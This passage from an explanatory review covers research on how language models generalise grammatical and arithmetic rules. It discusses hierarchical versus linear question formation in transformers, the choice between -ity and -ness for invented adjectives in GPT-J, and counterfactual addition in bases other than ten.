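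McCoy and colleagues then used an ordinary GRU to test the main reply to Chomsky, that evidence from one part of a language carries over to another. They trained it on both tasks together, with sentences that settled the rule for one task and left the other ambiguous. Clear evidence from the tense task raised the hierarchical share for questions from 1 to just 9 per cent. In one version, clear evidence from questions did settle the tense task, but the researchers suspect that the network had learned verb agreement from the question sentences themselves. Overall, the results gave the reply little support. The researchers add that people may be much more inclined to carry evidence over in this way, and that children can also use intonation and the meaning of what they hear.

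### Training on the whole sentence

Current language models are *transformers*, which use attention at every layer to combine information from all the words so far, instead of passing a hidden state from word to word. Early studies found that transformers, too, followed the linear rule for questions. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) reported that transformers could switch to the hierarchical rule long after their performance on ordinary test sentences had stopped improving, so the earlier studies might have ended training too soon.

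In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that the training objective also mattered. For example, the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question have 21 tokens together, including the punctuation and the marker that asks for a question. *Language modelling*, the next-token prediction used in pretraining, trains a model on all 21. The *sequence-to-sequence* objective of the earlier studies trains it only on the ten tokens of the question, with the statement as input.

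The researchers compared five training objectives on five tasks, with five runs of each. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, only the models trained on language modelling did well on every task. They averaged about 75 per cent on English questions, with some runs reaching 100 per cent. Models with the other objectives had the same long training on questions, so stopping training too early cannot fully explain the linear results.

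Ahuja and colleagues also trained a recurrent network (a GRU) by language modelling, and it learnt the hierarchical rule for questions. McCoy and colleagues, who trained their networks with the sequence-to-sequence objective, had concluded that learning this rule may require a built-in tree structure. The GRU result shows that this conclusion was too strong, at least for this task.

Architecture still makes a difference. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) tested transformers with an added stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits relative clauses, since a reader has to finish the inner clause before returning to the outer one. The stack gave transformers a much stronger hierarchical bias, especially for questions, but the benefit varied by task.

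### Two rules inside one network

A network that follows the linear rule may already contain a smaller network that follows the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues looked for such smaller networks inside a transformer by switching off some of its attention heads, the units that carry out attention, without changing any weights. After 15,000 training steps, the full network followed the hierarchical rule for only 30 per cent of the separating sentences. It followed that rule every time when one set of heads was switched off and never when a different set was, although in the second case it still answered all the ordinary test sentences correctly.

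The researchers selected the heads using a few sentences on which the two rules give different results, so the selection might have created the rules instead of uncovering them. But the same procedure failed on networks with random weights. The linear part appeared after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical part after about 9,000. At that point, the full network still followed the hierarchical rule only 5 per cent of the time. Both parts then persisted for most of training. When the researchers added 10,000 sentences that fitted only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a linear part.

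Longer training does not always favour the more general rule. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained transformers on an invented language with six categories of ten words and two permitted orders of the categories. A model that has learned the grammar but memorised no particular sentence should give each of the two million possible sentences the same probability, one in two million. Early in training, the probabilities of seen and unseen sentences rose together towards this value. In the larger models, seen sentences then became more probable than this and unseen ones less probable, which is a clear sign of memorisation. The smallest model's probabilities stayed close to one in two million.

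### The mix of sentences

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the ambiguous questions the same and changed the statements that the transformer only had to copy. In some, a relative clause interrupted the main clause, as in "the man who is tall is happy", while in others it came at the end. They trained 50 networks on each mixture of statements, and all of them were perfect on ordinary test sentences.

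None of the 50 networks learnt the hierarchical rule if the copied statements had relative clauses only at the end, or if there were no copied statements. Most networks learnt it when all the copied statements contained an interrupting clause. Next-word prediction may explain this. If nothing interrupts the main clause, a network can predict a verb from the noun just before it. An interrupting clause of varying length makes this unreliable, so the network has to track which noun belongs to which verb.

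This supports the reply to Chomsky better than McCoy and colleagues' results did, because the statements determined which rule the networks learnt for questions. But enough of the statements had to contain interrupting clauses. When only 1 per cent did, the networks reliably learnt the linear rule.

Networks trained on mixed data often never settled on one rule. Some switched back and forth between the rules during training, while their scores on ordinary sentences stayed perfect. The runs that did settle ended at either 0 or 100 per cent. An average of 50 per cent over several runs could therefore come from networks that each follow one rule consistently.

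The variety of sentence structures had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues varied the number of distinct structures among the copied statements, all of which had interrupting clauses. With at least 50 structures, training reliably led to the hierarchical rule, and with between 5 and 20 it was unstable. With fewer than five, training was stable, but the networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures in the training data. Qin and colleagues call this memorisation, but it is closer to very narrow generalisation, because the networks could form new questions as long as they had been trained on the structure.

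### The simplest grammar for all the data

The linear rule for questions is shorter to state, so it may seem odd that any network prefers the alternative. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a model trained on every word has to find a grammar for entire sentences, and that a hierarchical grammar can be the simpler one for that purpose. They tested this with a method that Amy Perfors and colleagues had used in 2011 to argue that a child could learn hierarchy from a general preference for simplicity. It scores a grammar G on data D by

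p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) × p(G)

The first factor on the right measures how well the grammar fits the data, and the second is higher for grammars with fewer rules and categories. Taking logarithms turns their product into a sum, and a total closer to zero is better. The data were sentences like "my zebra by the yak swims", in which the verb agrees with both the subject and the nearest noun. There were two datasets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12.

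| Grammar | Simplicity (120 types) | Fit (120 types) | Total (120 types) | Total (12 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of every sentence type | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any word may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The list is a grammar for pure memorisation, which fits the data best but becomes enormous as the variety grows. With 120 types, the hierarchical grammar has the best total because it reuses the same phrases in different places. With 12 types, there is too little variety to justify its extra rules, and the grammar without any structure has the best total.

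Transformers behaved accordingly. Each was trained on 50,000 sentences. Those trained on 120 types made the verb agree with the subject almost every time, while those trained on 12 types showed no preference for either rule. The match is encouraging, but it comes from two data sets and a task simpler than forming questions. It shows that transformers can behave as if they preferred the simplest grammar, but not that they compare grammars in this way.

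### What networks add to the argument about children

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn grammar with a relatively unconstrained architecture. Kodner, Payne and Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the amount of data makes the comparison unfair. A child hears at most about ten million words a year, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a child would need roughly 30,000 years to hear that many. They also argue that learning from limited data always requires limits on the rules the learner considers. If a model did learn from as little as a child hears, this would show that its architecture had useful biases.

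The objection about quantity is weaker against the small networks, which learnt the hierarchical rule from about 100,000 short sentences, although they were trained on each sentence many times. But Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, raise a difficulty that applies to these networks too. Developers have tried a vast number of designs and kept those that handled language best, so the transformer is a product of selection for language. Its success cannot show that a learner without biases that suit language would succeed, and its failures are little guide to people, whose biases differ. A fair test would draw learners at random from those with no special aptitude for language, and Chemla and Nefdt know of no attempt to do this.

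The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a learner can acquire the hierarchical rule for questions without being given phrase structure or seeing a question that requires the rule. This is possible if it learns to predict whole sentences and enough of the other sentences it sees are of the right kind. Experiments on networks cannot settle whether children's experience meets these conditions.

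### Pretrained models and linear order

All these networks learnt only from artificial sentences. Pretraining on ordinary text can itself give a model a hierarchical bias, so a pretrained model's success would be weaker evidence about its architecture. It is still useful to know how abstract a pretrained model's grammar is, and Wilson, Petty and Frank investigated this in *How Abstract Is Linguistic Generalization in Large Language Models?* using nouns that were new to the models.

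In English, the object of an active sentence can become the subject of a passive one. Someone who hears "she sprayed the dax" can infer that "the dax was sprayed" is also possible, without knowing what a dax is. The models made this kind of inference well when they had seen both contexts in pretraining, such as the active and passive uses of "spray". Their internal representations place words with similar meanings close together, so they could treat the new noun like the words near it.

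The models failed when an inference required them to apply the general relation between active and passive to an arbitrary verb, in contexts they had not seen paired. They tended to go by linear order instead. Suppose a learner knows only that daxes chase wugs. If it has the general relation, it expects "the wug was chased by the dax", but if it goes by linear order, it expects "the dax was chased by the wug", which reverses who chased whom. The models had learned many particular relations between sentences from their training text, but their answers did not follow the more abstract relation behind them.

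### Equal test loss, different rules

Developers usually judge a language model's training by its *loss*, the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Test loss is the same average on text kept out of training. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even a perfect test loss does not determine how a model will extend a rule.

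One example is a language of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules together define it. A string must have as many a's as b's, and no a can come after a b. Given the opening "aa", a model that has learnt the language might add "bb" to make "aabb", which satisfies both rules.

If the model is given the opening "abaa", the second rule is already broken, so no continuation can produce a string in the language. The model could still follow the first rule by adding "bb", which would give three a's and three b's. Adding "b" or "bbb" would leave the numbers unequal. Reizinger and colleagues call it *rule extrapolation* when a model follows one rule even though the other is already broken.

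Test loss cannot reveal which continuation a model will choose. If p(x) is the true probability of a string x and q(x) is the probability that the model gives it, the model's average loss per string exceeds the lowest possible value by

Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Every string that begins with "abaa" has p(x) = 0, so it adds nothing to the sum. Two models can therefore agree on every string of the language and reach the lowest possible loss, yet continue "abaa" in different ways. More data from the same language would not remove this difference, because none of it would begin with "abaa". Statisticians call a property that the data cannot determine *non-identifiable*.

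Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it openings of eight letters that broke the second rule. Averaged over 20 runs, it made the numbers of a's and b's equal in 43.7 per cent of cases, while an untrained network never did. They then trained two more models, one with an added objective that encouraged following the first rule and one with an added objective that discouraged it. All three models reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they followed the rule. The first model's behaviour on unfamiliar openings therefore came from its inductive bias.

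Hardly any string is strictly impossible in natural text, but a rare one has almost no effect on a model's average loss. Suppose one document in a million has an unusual form, and a model's loss on it is 10 bits higher than necessary. This raises the average loss per document by 0.00001 bits, which is too little to notice. Reizinger and colleagues prove a similar result for in-context learning. They take a model capable of it and swap its two most probable answers after certain long prompts. The new model gets these prompts wrong, but they are so rare that its loss can be arbitrarily close to the original's.

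A low test loss is good evidence that a model predicts familiar kinds of text well, but very weak evidence about which rule it would apply to unfamiliar text. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) found large differences in the rules models applied, even without any additional objective. They trained 270 small transformers to recognise properly nested brackets, using examples that a model could also classify by counting opening and closing brackets. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary test strings. On strings like ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but are not properly nested, some models applied the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few looked only at the first bracket, a rule that would have failed on many of the ordinary strings, so a model can follow one rule on familiar inputs and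 a cruder one on unfamiliar inputs.

Li and colleagues also found a way to predict which rule a model follows without testing it on sentences that distinguish the two rules. They examined 79 transformers that formed questions perfectly from ambiguous sentences. On the distinguishing sentences, some of these models followed the linear rule and others the hierarchical rule. In some models, an attention head focused on the main auxiliary just before the model began its question, even for ambiguous sentences. Most models with such a head followed the hierarchical rule. Disabling these heads left the models' questions essentially unchanged, so the heads help predict the rule but probably don't carry it out.

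## Nouns from made-up adjectives: rules or remembered words

The networks that formed questions followed a linear or a hierarchical rule, but a learner can also generalise by resemblance to stored examples, which linguists call *analogy*. Many English speakers accept "splang" as the past tense of the invented verb "spling" because "sing", "ring" and "sink" change their vowel in the same way, although most verbs take -ed.

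When all similar examples behave alike, a rule and an analogy give the same answer. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) therefore chose a pattern that is regular for some words and variable for others. In English, adding -ity or -ness turns an adjective into a noun. Adjectives in -able mostly take -ity ("availability") and those in -ish take -ness ("selfishness"), but some adjectives in -ive and -ous take -ity and others take -ness. For example, people usually write "sensitivity" but "manipulativeness".

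### Two hundred invented adjectives

The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of these four endings, including "tegornable", "friquish", "cormasive" and "momogorous", using a program that imitates the letter patterns of real adjectives. They tested GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights released in 2021. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could check that it contained neither the invented adjectives nor the nouns made from them.

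They computed the probability GPT-J gave each of the two possible nouns, such as "cormasivity" and "cormasiveness", and counted the more probable one as its choice. Because a prompt's wording can change a model's answer, they averaged the results over 12 prompts.

### A rule learner and an analogical model

Hofmann and colleagues then fitted two established psychological models to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile, to see which would make the same choices as GPT-J. One of them, the *Minimal Generalization Learner*, learns rules from individual pairs of words, merging pairs with shared sounds into more general rules. Each rule's reliability score is the share of matching words that obey it, adjusted for the number of matching words. The learner applies the most reliable rule that fits the new adjective.

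The *Generalized Context Model* works by analogy. It stores all the pairs and compares a new adjective with each of them. In simplified form, it calculates

support for -ity = Σ (similarity to a stored adjective × weight of its noun)

over all the stored adjectives that take -ity, does the same for -ness, and chooses the ending with more support. A few very similar words can outweigh many less similar ones.

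Both models come in two versions. One counts every word once, however common it is, and the other counts every occurrence, so that a noun found 1,000 times has 1,000 times the weight of a noun found once. Linguists call this counting by types or by tokens. (A token in this sense is one occurrence of a word, not a piece of text that a model processes.)

The models predict different nouns for the invented adjective "pepulative". The most reliable rule that fits it is that adjectives in -tive take -ity, so both versions of the rule learner predict "pepulativity". The analogical model compares it with similar words. The Pile contains 88 different nouns in -lativity and 27 in -lativeness, so the version that counts different words also predicts -ity. But some of the most similar adjectives have very common nouns in -ness. For example, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times and "manipulativity"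 only 26 times. The version that counts every occurrence therefore predicts "pepulativeness". GPT-J also predicts "pepulativeness".

### Which model matched GPT-J

The table gives the share of invented adjectives for which each model made the same choice as GPT-J.

| Ending | Rules, counting words | Rules, counting occurrences | Analogy, counting words | Analogy, counting occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
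| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

For -able and -ish, every model always chose the usual ending, so these words cannot show which kind of model GPT-J resembles. The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and 'memories'*, uses "friquish" as an example of analogy, and attributes GPT-J's choice of "friquishness" to words like "selfish". But a rule that adjectives in -ish take -ness explains this choice equally well.

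The analogical model that counts occurrences matched GPT-J best on both variable endings. For -ous, its lead over all the other models was statistically significant. For -ive, it was only 2.6 percentage points ahead of the rule learner that counts occurrences, a difference that could be due to chance. Its predictions still differed from GPT-J's on about three in ten of the variable words.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that rules cannot produce all of GPT-J's nouns. But their results are evidence only against the rules that this particular learner can form, and a different set of rules might match GPT-J better. Neither model explains why GPT-J preferred "turgeishity" and "prienishity" with one of the prompts, although the Pile contains no noun ending in -ishity.

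### Nearly 50,000 real adjectives

Analogy depends on remembered examples, so the researchers also tested how much GPT-J had retained about real words. They took 48,995 adjectives with ten different endings from the Pile. For 89.5 per cent of them, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile. The ending -ive is a poor guide to which noun is more common, since the Pile contains about 4,500 different nouns in -ivity and 2,400 in -iveness. GPT-J still preferred the more common noun for 84 per cent of the adjectives in -ive, so it had evidently stored a great deal about individual words.

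It might still use a rule where the pattern is regular and rely on memory elsewhere. Traditional rule theories hold that a speaker who has the rule for "selfishness" does not need to store the word, so its frequency should have no effect. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile and measured GPT-J's confidence in that noun:

confidence = log p(noun found in the Pile) − log p(noun not found there)

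If the two probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0002, the known noun is 100 times more probable, so the confidence is 2 in base-10 logarithms. For all ten endings and all 12 prompts, GPT-J's confidence was higher for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most ten times.

Frequency mattered most for the endings where adjectives were most divided. Entropy, the measure of this division, is zero if all adjectives with an ending usually form the same kind of noun and one bit if they are split evenly. It accounted for about 75 per cent of the variation in how much frequency raised GPT-J's confidence. This fits analogy well, because similar words are enough to determine the noun when they all follow the same pattern, but the memory of the word itself matters more when they don't.

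Hofmann and colleagues infer that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of the endings, but their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The frequency effect does suggest that GPT-J stores at least some regular words. But a model trained to predict text will make common words more probable even if it also has a rule, and the addition network of Du and colleagues stored particular answers as well as having a working rule. Only tests with invented words exclude the influence of stored words, and for invented words with regular endings, the rule learner and the analogical model fitted GPT-J's behaviour equally well.

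### Counting words or occurrences

Earlier research had concluded that people also form such nouns by analogy, but that they count each word once, however often they meet it. On this view, a person's mental dictionary has one entry for "manipulativeness". GPT-J would have no such entries and would generalise over all 1,544 occurrences of the word.

To compare GPT-J with people, the researchers asked volunteers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. Twenty-two native English speakers completed the survey, most or all of them university-educated. Each judged half the adjectives, so every adjective received 11 judgements, and the researchers took the majority choice as the human answer. They also tested GPT-4, but could not obtain its probabilities, so they prompted it to choose a noun.

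The next table shows how often each model matched the human majority. The last column, taken from the study's preprint (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024), shows how much people agreed with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Ending | Rules, words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, words | Analogy, occurrences | GPT-J | GPT-4 | Agreement among people |
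|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.3% | 96% | 0.587 |
| -ish | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.899 |
| -ive | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% | 63.2% | 44% | 0.096 |
| -ous | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% | 50.3% | 40% | 0.054 |

The analogical model that counts each word once matched people best, as the mental dictionary theory predicts. But with only 50 adjectives for each ending, it beat the version that counts every occurrence by just three adjectives in -ive and six in -ous. People also hardly agreed with one another on these two endings. Although all 11 judges chose -ness for "rebelorous", 13 of the 22 participants generally preferred -ity for adjectives in -ous and nine preferred -ness. Another 11 judges might well have produced a different majority for many adjectives. The claim that people count words therefore rests more on the earlier research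 than on this survey.

In a second comparison, Hofmann and colleagues used a set of 2,835 rare English words. People tend to find a rare word such as "precancellation" familiar because they recognise its parts. They rated the words with recognisable parts as more familiar than those without, but GPT-J gave the words with recognisable parts lower probabilities. Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, told Ravindran, in *Q & As with Janet Pierrehumbert*, that language models "absolutely do not" recognise known words inside complex ones. The comparison only weakly supports this claim, because probability is not the same as familiarity. GPT-J's training rewards it for predicting how often a word occurs, so even a model that recognised every part of "precancellation" ought to give it a low probability.

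### The results for GPT-4

GPT-4 matched people less well than GPT-J did on both variable endings, and Hofmann and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 depends even more than GPT-J on how often words occur. GPT-4 scored 40 per cent on -ous, or 20 adjectives out of 50. Tossing a coin would give a score that low or lower about one time in ten. The drop from GPT-J to GPT-4 on -ive is larger, at nearly ten adjectives, but the two models were tested in different ways.

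The preprint also compares GPT-4 with the psychological models. For -ous, the versions that count every occurrence of a word matched GPT-4 better (76 per cent for rules and 80 per cent for analogy) than the versions that count each word once (68 and 64 per cent). This is some evidence that occurrences matter to GPT-4, but analogy's lead of two adjectives is almost no evidence about whether GPT-4 uses rules. For -ive, no model matched GPT-4 more than half the time. The comparison is also limited because the psychological models learnt from the Pile, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

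### From matching choices to a mechanism

A psychological model can reproduce a network's choices without working in the same way, and a dispute about a smaller model, GPT-2 small, illustrates the difficulty. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed the model through its training. They found that its predictions distinguished classes of verbs (for example, "give" and "sell" versus "go" and "walk") before distinguishing the verbs within a class, and concluded that abstraction drives the model's learning.

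Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, obtained the same order from simulated learners that only memorise. Each learner estimates which words follow a verb v from that verb's own examples, without using any other verb:

p(word | v) = (times the word followed v + k) / (n + kV)

Here n is the number of words observed after v, V is the vocabulary size, and k controls how slowly the learner moves away from its initial assumption that all words are equally likely. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, observing a word once raises its probability from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent if k is 0.001, but only to 0.2 per cent if k is 1.

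Differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98 per cent of the simulations with k at 0.1 or below, but differences between classes appeared first in 70 per cent of those with k at 1. A cautious memoriser can therefore look like a learner that starts with abstract classes, because chance details of single examples hardly affect it.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that stored examples and abstractions are separate in a neural network. What a network learns about "give" includes the features that "give" shares with "sell", and the same weights encode both. In GPT-J's case, the analogical model's better fit shows that the choices depend on similar words and their frequency, but not that GPT-J keeps a list of nouns and compares each new adjective with them.

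Changing a network's internal activity gives more direct evidence. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examined how Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 choose between "a" and "an". The experimenters created 500 artificial internal representations, with little similarity to those of any real word, and shifted them between a point typical of words starting with a consonant and one typical of words starting with a vowel. Almost all led to "a" near the consonant point, and most led to "an" near the vowel point. Resemblance to particular words is unlikely to explain this, so the models probably use an abstract feature of sound. However, the choice between "a" and "an" is highly regular, so a model could use an abstract feature there and still depend on similar words to choose between -ity and -ness.

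Analogy may not explain other kinds of generalisation either. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes an analogical model built to predict people's judgements about unfamiliar adjective-noun combinations. This model did worse than the best language model, which suggests that the language model was also combining the meanings of the two words.

### Evidence from other models

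*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the GPT-J result as a finding about language models in general. No one seems to have published a repeat of the -ity and -ness experiment on a newer model, so support for the wider claim has to come from related experiments.

Several of these studies also find that frequency has a strong influence. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek word forms, cites a 2023 finding that language models asked to inflect an invented word tend to give the form of a common real word instead. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), small transformers learnt Spanish verb forms. Their accuracy depended more on how common a pattern was in training than on whether it was regular, and none of them treated invented verbs as people do.

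Models may struggle with new words partly because of how they split words into pieces. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Unlike “Likely”, “Unlike” is Unlikely*, found that this splitting makes it harder for models to form new words with some kinds of prefix or suffix. GPT-J's choice between two invented nouns could therefore depend partly on how each is split, which neither psychological model takes into account.

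*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) provides the closest comparison with people. Wilson and Frank taught people and several small models the invented verb "blorked" using only active sentences, then tested them on passive ones. In one experiment, the things that blorked were always white and the things they blorked were always red, a pattern that matches no known English verb. People did almost as well on passive sentences as on active ones, and the small difference could have been due to chance. All the models did clearly worse on the passives. The models succeeded only when the nouns let the new verb mean something like an existing one, as when people blork drinks. This supports the view that models' generalisations stay closer to particular known words than people's do, but the largest of these models had only 2.8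 billion weights, fewer than half as many as GPT-J.

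## Addition in base ten and in base nine

Addition has an exact rule, whereas the choice between -ity and -ness for an English adjective does not. It is therefore easier to say what a model ought to have learnt about addition. Changing the number base alters the answers but not the method, so researchers can test whether a model has learnt to add in general or only in base ten.

In base ten, 27 + 62 = 89. Base nine has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the place to its right. In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 makes nine, which is 10 in base nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100. Converting to base ten confirms this, because 25 + 56 = 81, which is 9 × 9.

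A model that answers 89 to the base-nine question has given the base-ten answer. It may have stored "27 + 62 = 89" during training, or it may have calculated 89 with a rule that works for any two numbers in base ten. In the second case the model has generalised, but it has used the rule in the wrong base. As with the knights and knaves whose roles were swapped, a memorisation score could not distinguish the two cases.

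### Two-digit sums in five bases

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave four language models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. For every base except ten, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-ten answer, so a solver that always adds in base ten would score zero.

In the comprehension check, the models had to name the number that comes after a given one. Half the questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, such as 18 in base nine, where the next number is 20. The other half used numbers ending in 0. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four models.

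| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, answer only | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Sums, with written working | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Sums, with working and 16 solved examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Comprehension check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

A solver that counted in base ten would still pass half the check's base-nine questions, because their answers are the same in both bases (21 comes after 20, for example). If all of GPT-4's mistakes were in the other half, where it had to carry, it carried correctly 80 per cent of the time. A solver that got each carry right that often would solve about 64 per cent of the sums with two carries, and more of those with one. GPT-4 solved at most 39 per cent without examples, so misunderstanding base nine can explain only some of its failures.

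Counting in base ten instead of base nine could explain nearly all the errors that two of the other models made on the base-nine sums. An early version of Claude passed 48 per cent of the base-nine checks and Google's PaLM-2 passed 54 per cent, about what a model would score by counting in base ten. Neither solved more than about 2 per cent of the base-nine sums, although both were almost perfect in base ten when they gave only the answer.

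The models generally did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to ten. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so both are probably more common in the training text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base-nine sums might be slightly harder than base-ten ones because their answers have more digits on average, but base-eight answers are longer still, and GPT-4 did far better in base eight than in base nine. If it had one method that worked in any base, it should have done about as well in both.

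Longer numbers also lowered accuracy less in base ten than in other bases. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy with written working fell from 98 to 83 per cent in base ten and from 39 to 15 per cent in base nine. Wu and colleagues interpret the smaller drop in base ten as a sign of memorisation. A well-practised rule for base ten explains it better, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen most of them added.

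### Written working and solved examples

Wu and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt so that the models would write out their working. This raised GPT-4's accuracy in bases 9, 11 and 16 but lowered it in base 8. The instruction also reduced PaLM-2's accuracy in base ten from 99 to 82 per cent. The researchers suggest that it may lead a model to treat an easy problem as hard. Alternatively, the model may have memorised answers without learning how to derive them, and so make mistakes when it has to write out the steps.

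Solved examples helped GPT-4 much more. With 16 in the prompt, its base-nine score rose from 39 to 88 per cent. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained and that further examples were adding little. But examples in a prompt do not change the weights, so GPT-4 must already have had most of what base-nine addition requires, and its low score without examples was partly a failure to use it.

### The same pattern in other tasks

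The study altered ten other tasks in the same way. For example, one task was to run programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In the card game SET, three cards normally form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The altered rule required exactly two of the cards to show the same number of shapes. The table gives GPT-4's results when it wrote out its working. Where the table gives a range, it covers several versions of the same change.

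| Altered task | Usual version | Altered version | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs that count from 1 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Logic with premises that contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
| Placing objects with compass directions changed | 98% | 9–71% | 100% |
| Drawing objects upside down or rotated | 86% | 47–52% | 87–99% |
| Finding notes of a melody in another key | 64% | 45% | 94% |
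| Judging chess openings with knights and bishops swapped | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Completing a set of cards under a changed rule | 100% | 61% | 96% |

In the chess task, GPT-4 always stated the new starting squares correctly, but it did little better than chance at judging whether an opening was legal. In the compass task, it always gave the correct new coordinates for north, south, east and west, which it had to state along with its answer. But when all four directions were reversed, it placed all the objects correctly in only 9 per cent of rooms. Guessing would have achieved about 17 per cent, so GPT-4 was probably still using the usual directions.

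Some of these comparisons are fairer than others. Musicians often find a note in the familiar key first and then transpose it, a step the usual version doesn't need. The logic task, by contrast, allows a shortcut. It makes premises false by replacing words, for instance "dogs" with "headphones", and a model could reverse the replacement and solve the familiar problem. This may be why GPT-4 did so well on it.

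Models that did better on a usual task mostly did better on its altered version too, so they had learnt something that carries over. Wu and colleagues conclude that one model can both reason and recite. They did not test people, but they expect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar conditions if rushed, though not necessarily if given enough time. That is plausible for base-nine sums but less obvious for chess with swapped pieces.

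### Later models in other bases

*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) reports that the reasoning model o1-mini and GPT-4o, a 2024 successor to GPT-4, solved every problem in a small test of bases other than ten, even when random symbols replaced the usual ones. But o1-mini struggled with other puzzles in the study when unfamiliar symbols stood for the operations.

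The working of reasoning models can show how they adapt addition to another base. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gave such models the addition prompt from Wu and colleagues. In one example, a model solves 66 + 50 in base seven. It adds 6 and 5 in the second column to get eleven, divides by seven, writes the remainder 4 and carries 1, which gives 146. It then converts both numbers to base ten and checks that 48 + 35 = 83. The model adapts column addition to base seven correctly here, but a single example cannot show how often models do so.

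Later models can make mistakes without reverting to base ten. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) describes a base-five problem, 421200 + 411, that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong. The correct answer is 422111, and adding in base ten would give 421611. DeepSeek-V3 answered 422211. It carried correctly from the third column from the right, but wrote a 2 in that column instead of a 1. This is an execution error, since the rest of the answer follows the base-five rule.

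A language model can use the usual meaning of a familiar operation even after the prompt has redefined it. In the algebra of true and false statements, AB usually means that A and B are both true, A + B that at least one of them is, and A′ that A is false. In a test from *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), the prompt defined AB to mean A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under the new definition, the expression is always true. A GPT model and a Gemini model answered B, which is correct only under the usual definition, while a third model applied the new one.

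### Sums written as sentences

In *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), a sum can look like an ordinary question. Each prompt lists which word stands for which digit or sign, then gives a sum in those words. In one list, "what" means 3, "is" means 4, "the" means 8, "capital" means 2, "of" means 5 and "France" means the plus sign. The first six words of "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" then stand for 34825 +, and the rest stands for 6071 =. The correct answer is 40896, so a model that answers "Paris" has failed the task.

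De Leeuw and colleagues used the same five sums at every level of difficulty and changed only the symbols. They ran each prompt ten times, so each figure in the table is the share of correct answers out of 50.

| What the symbols form | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unconnected words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
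| An ordinary statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
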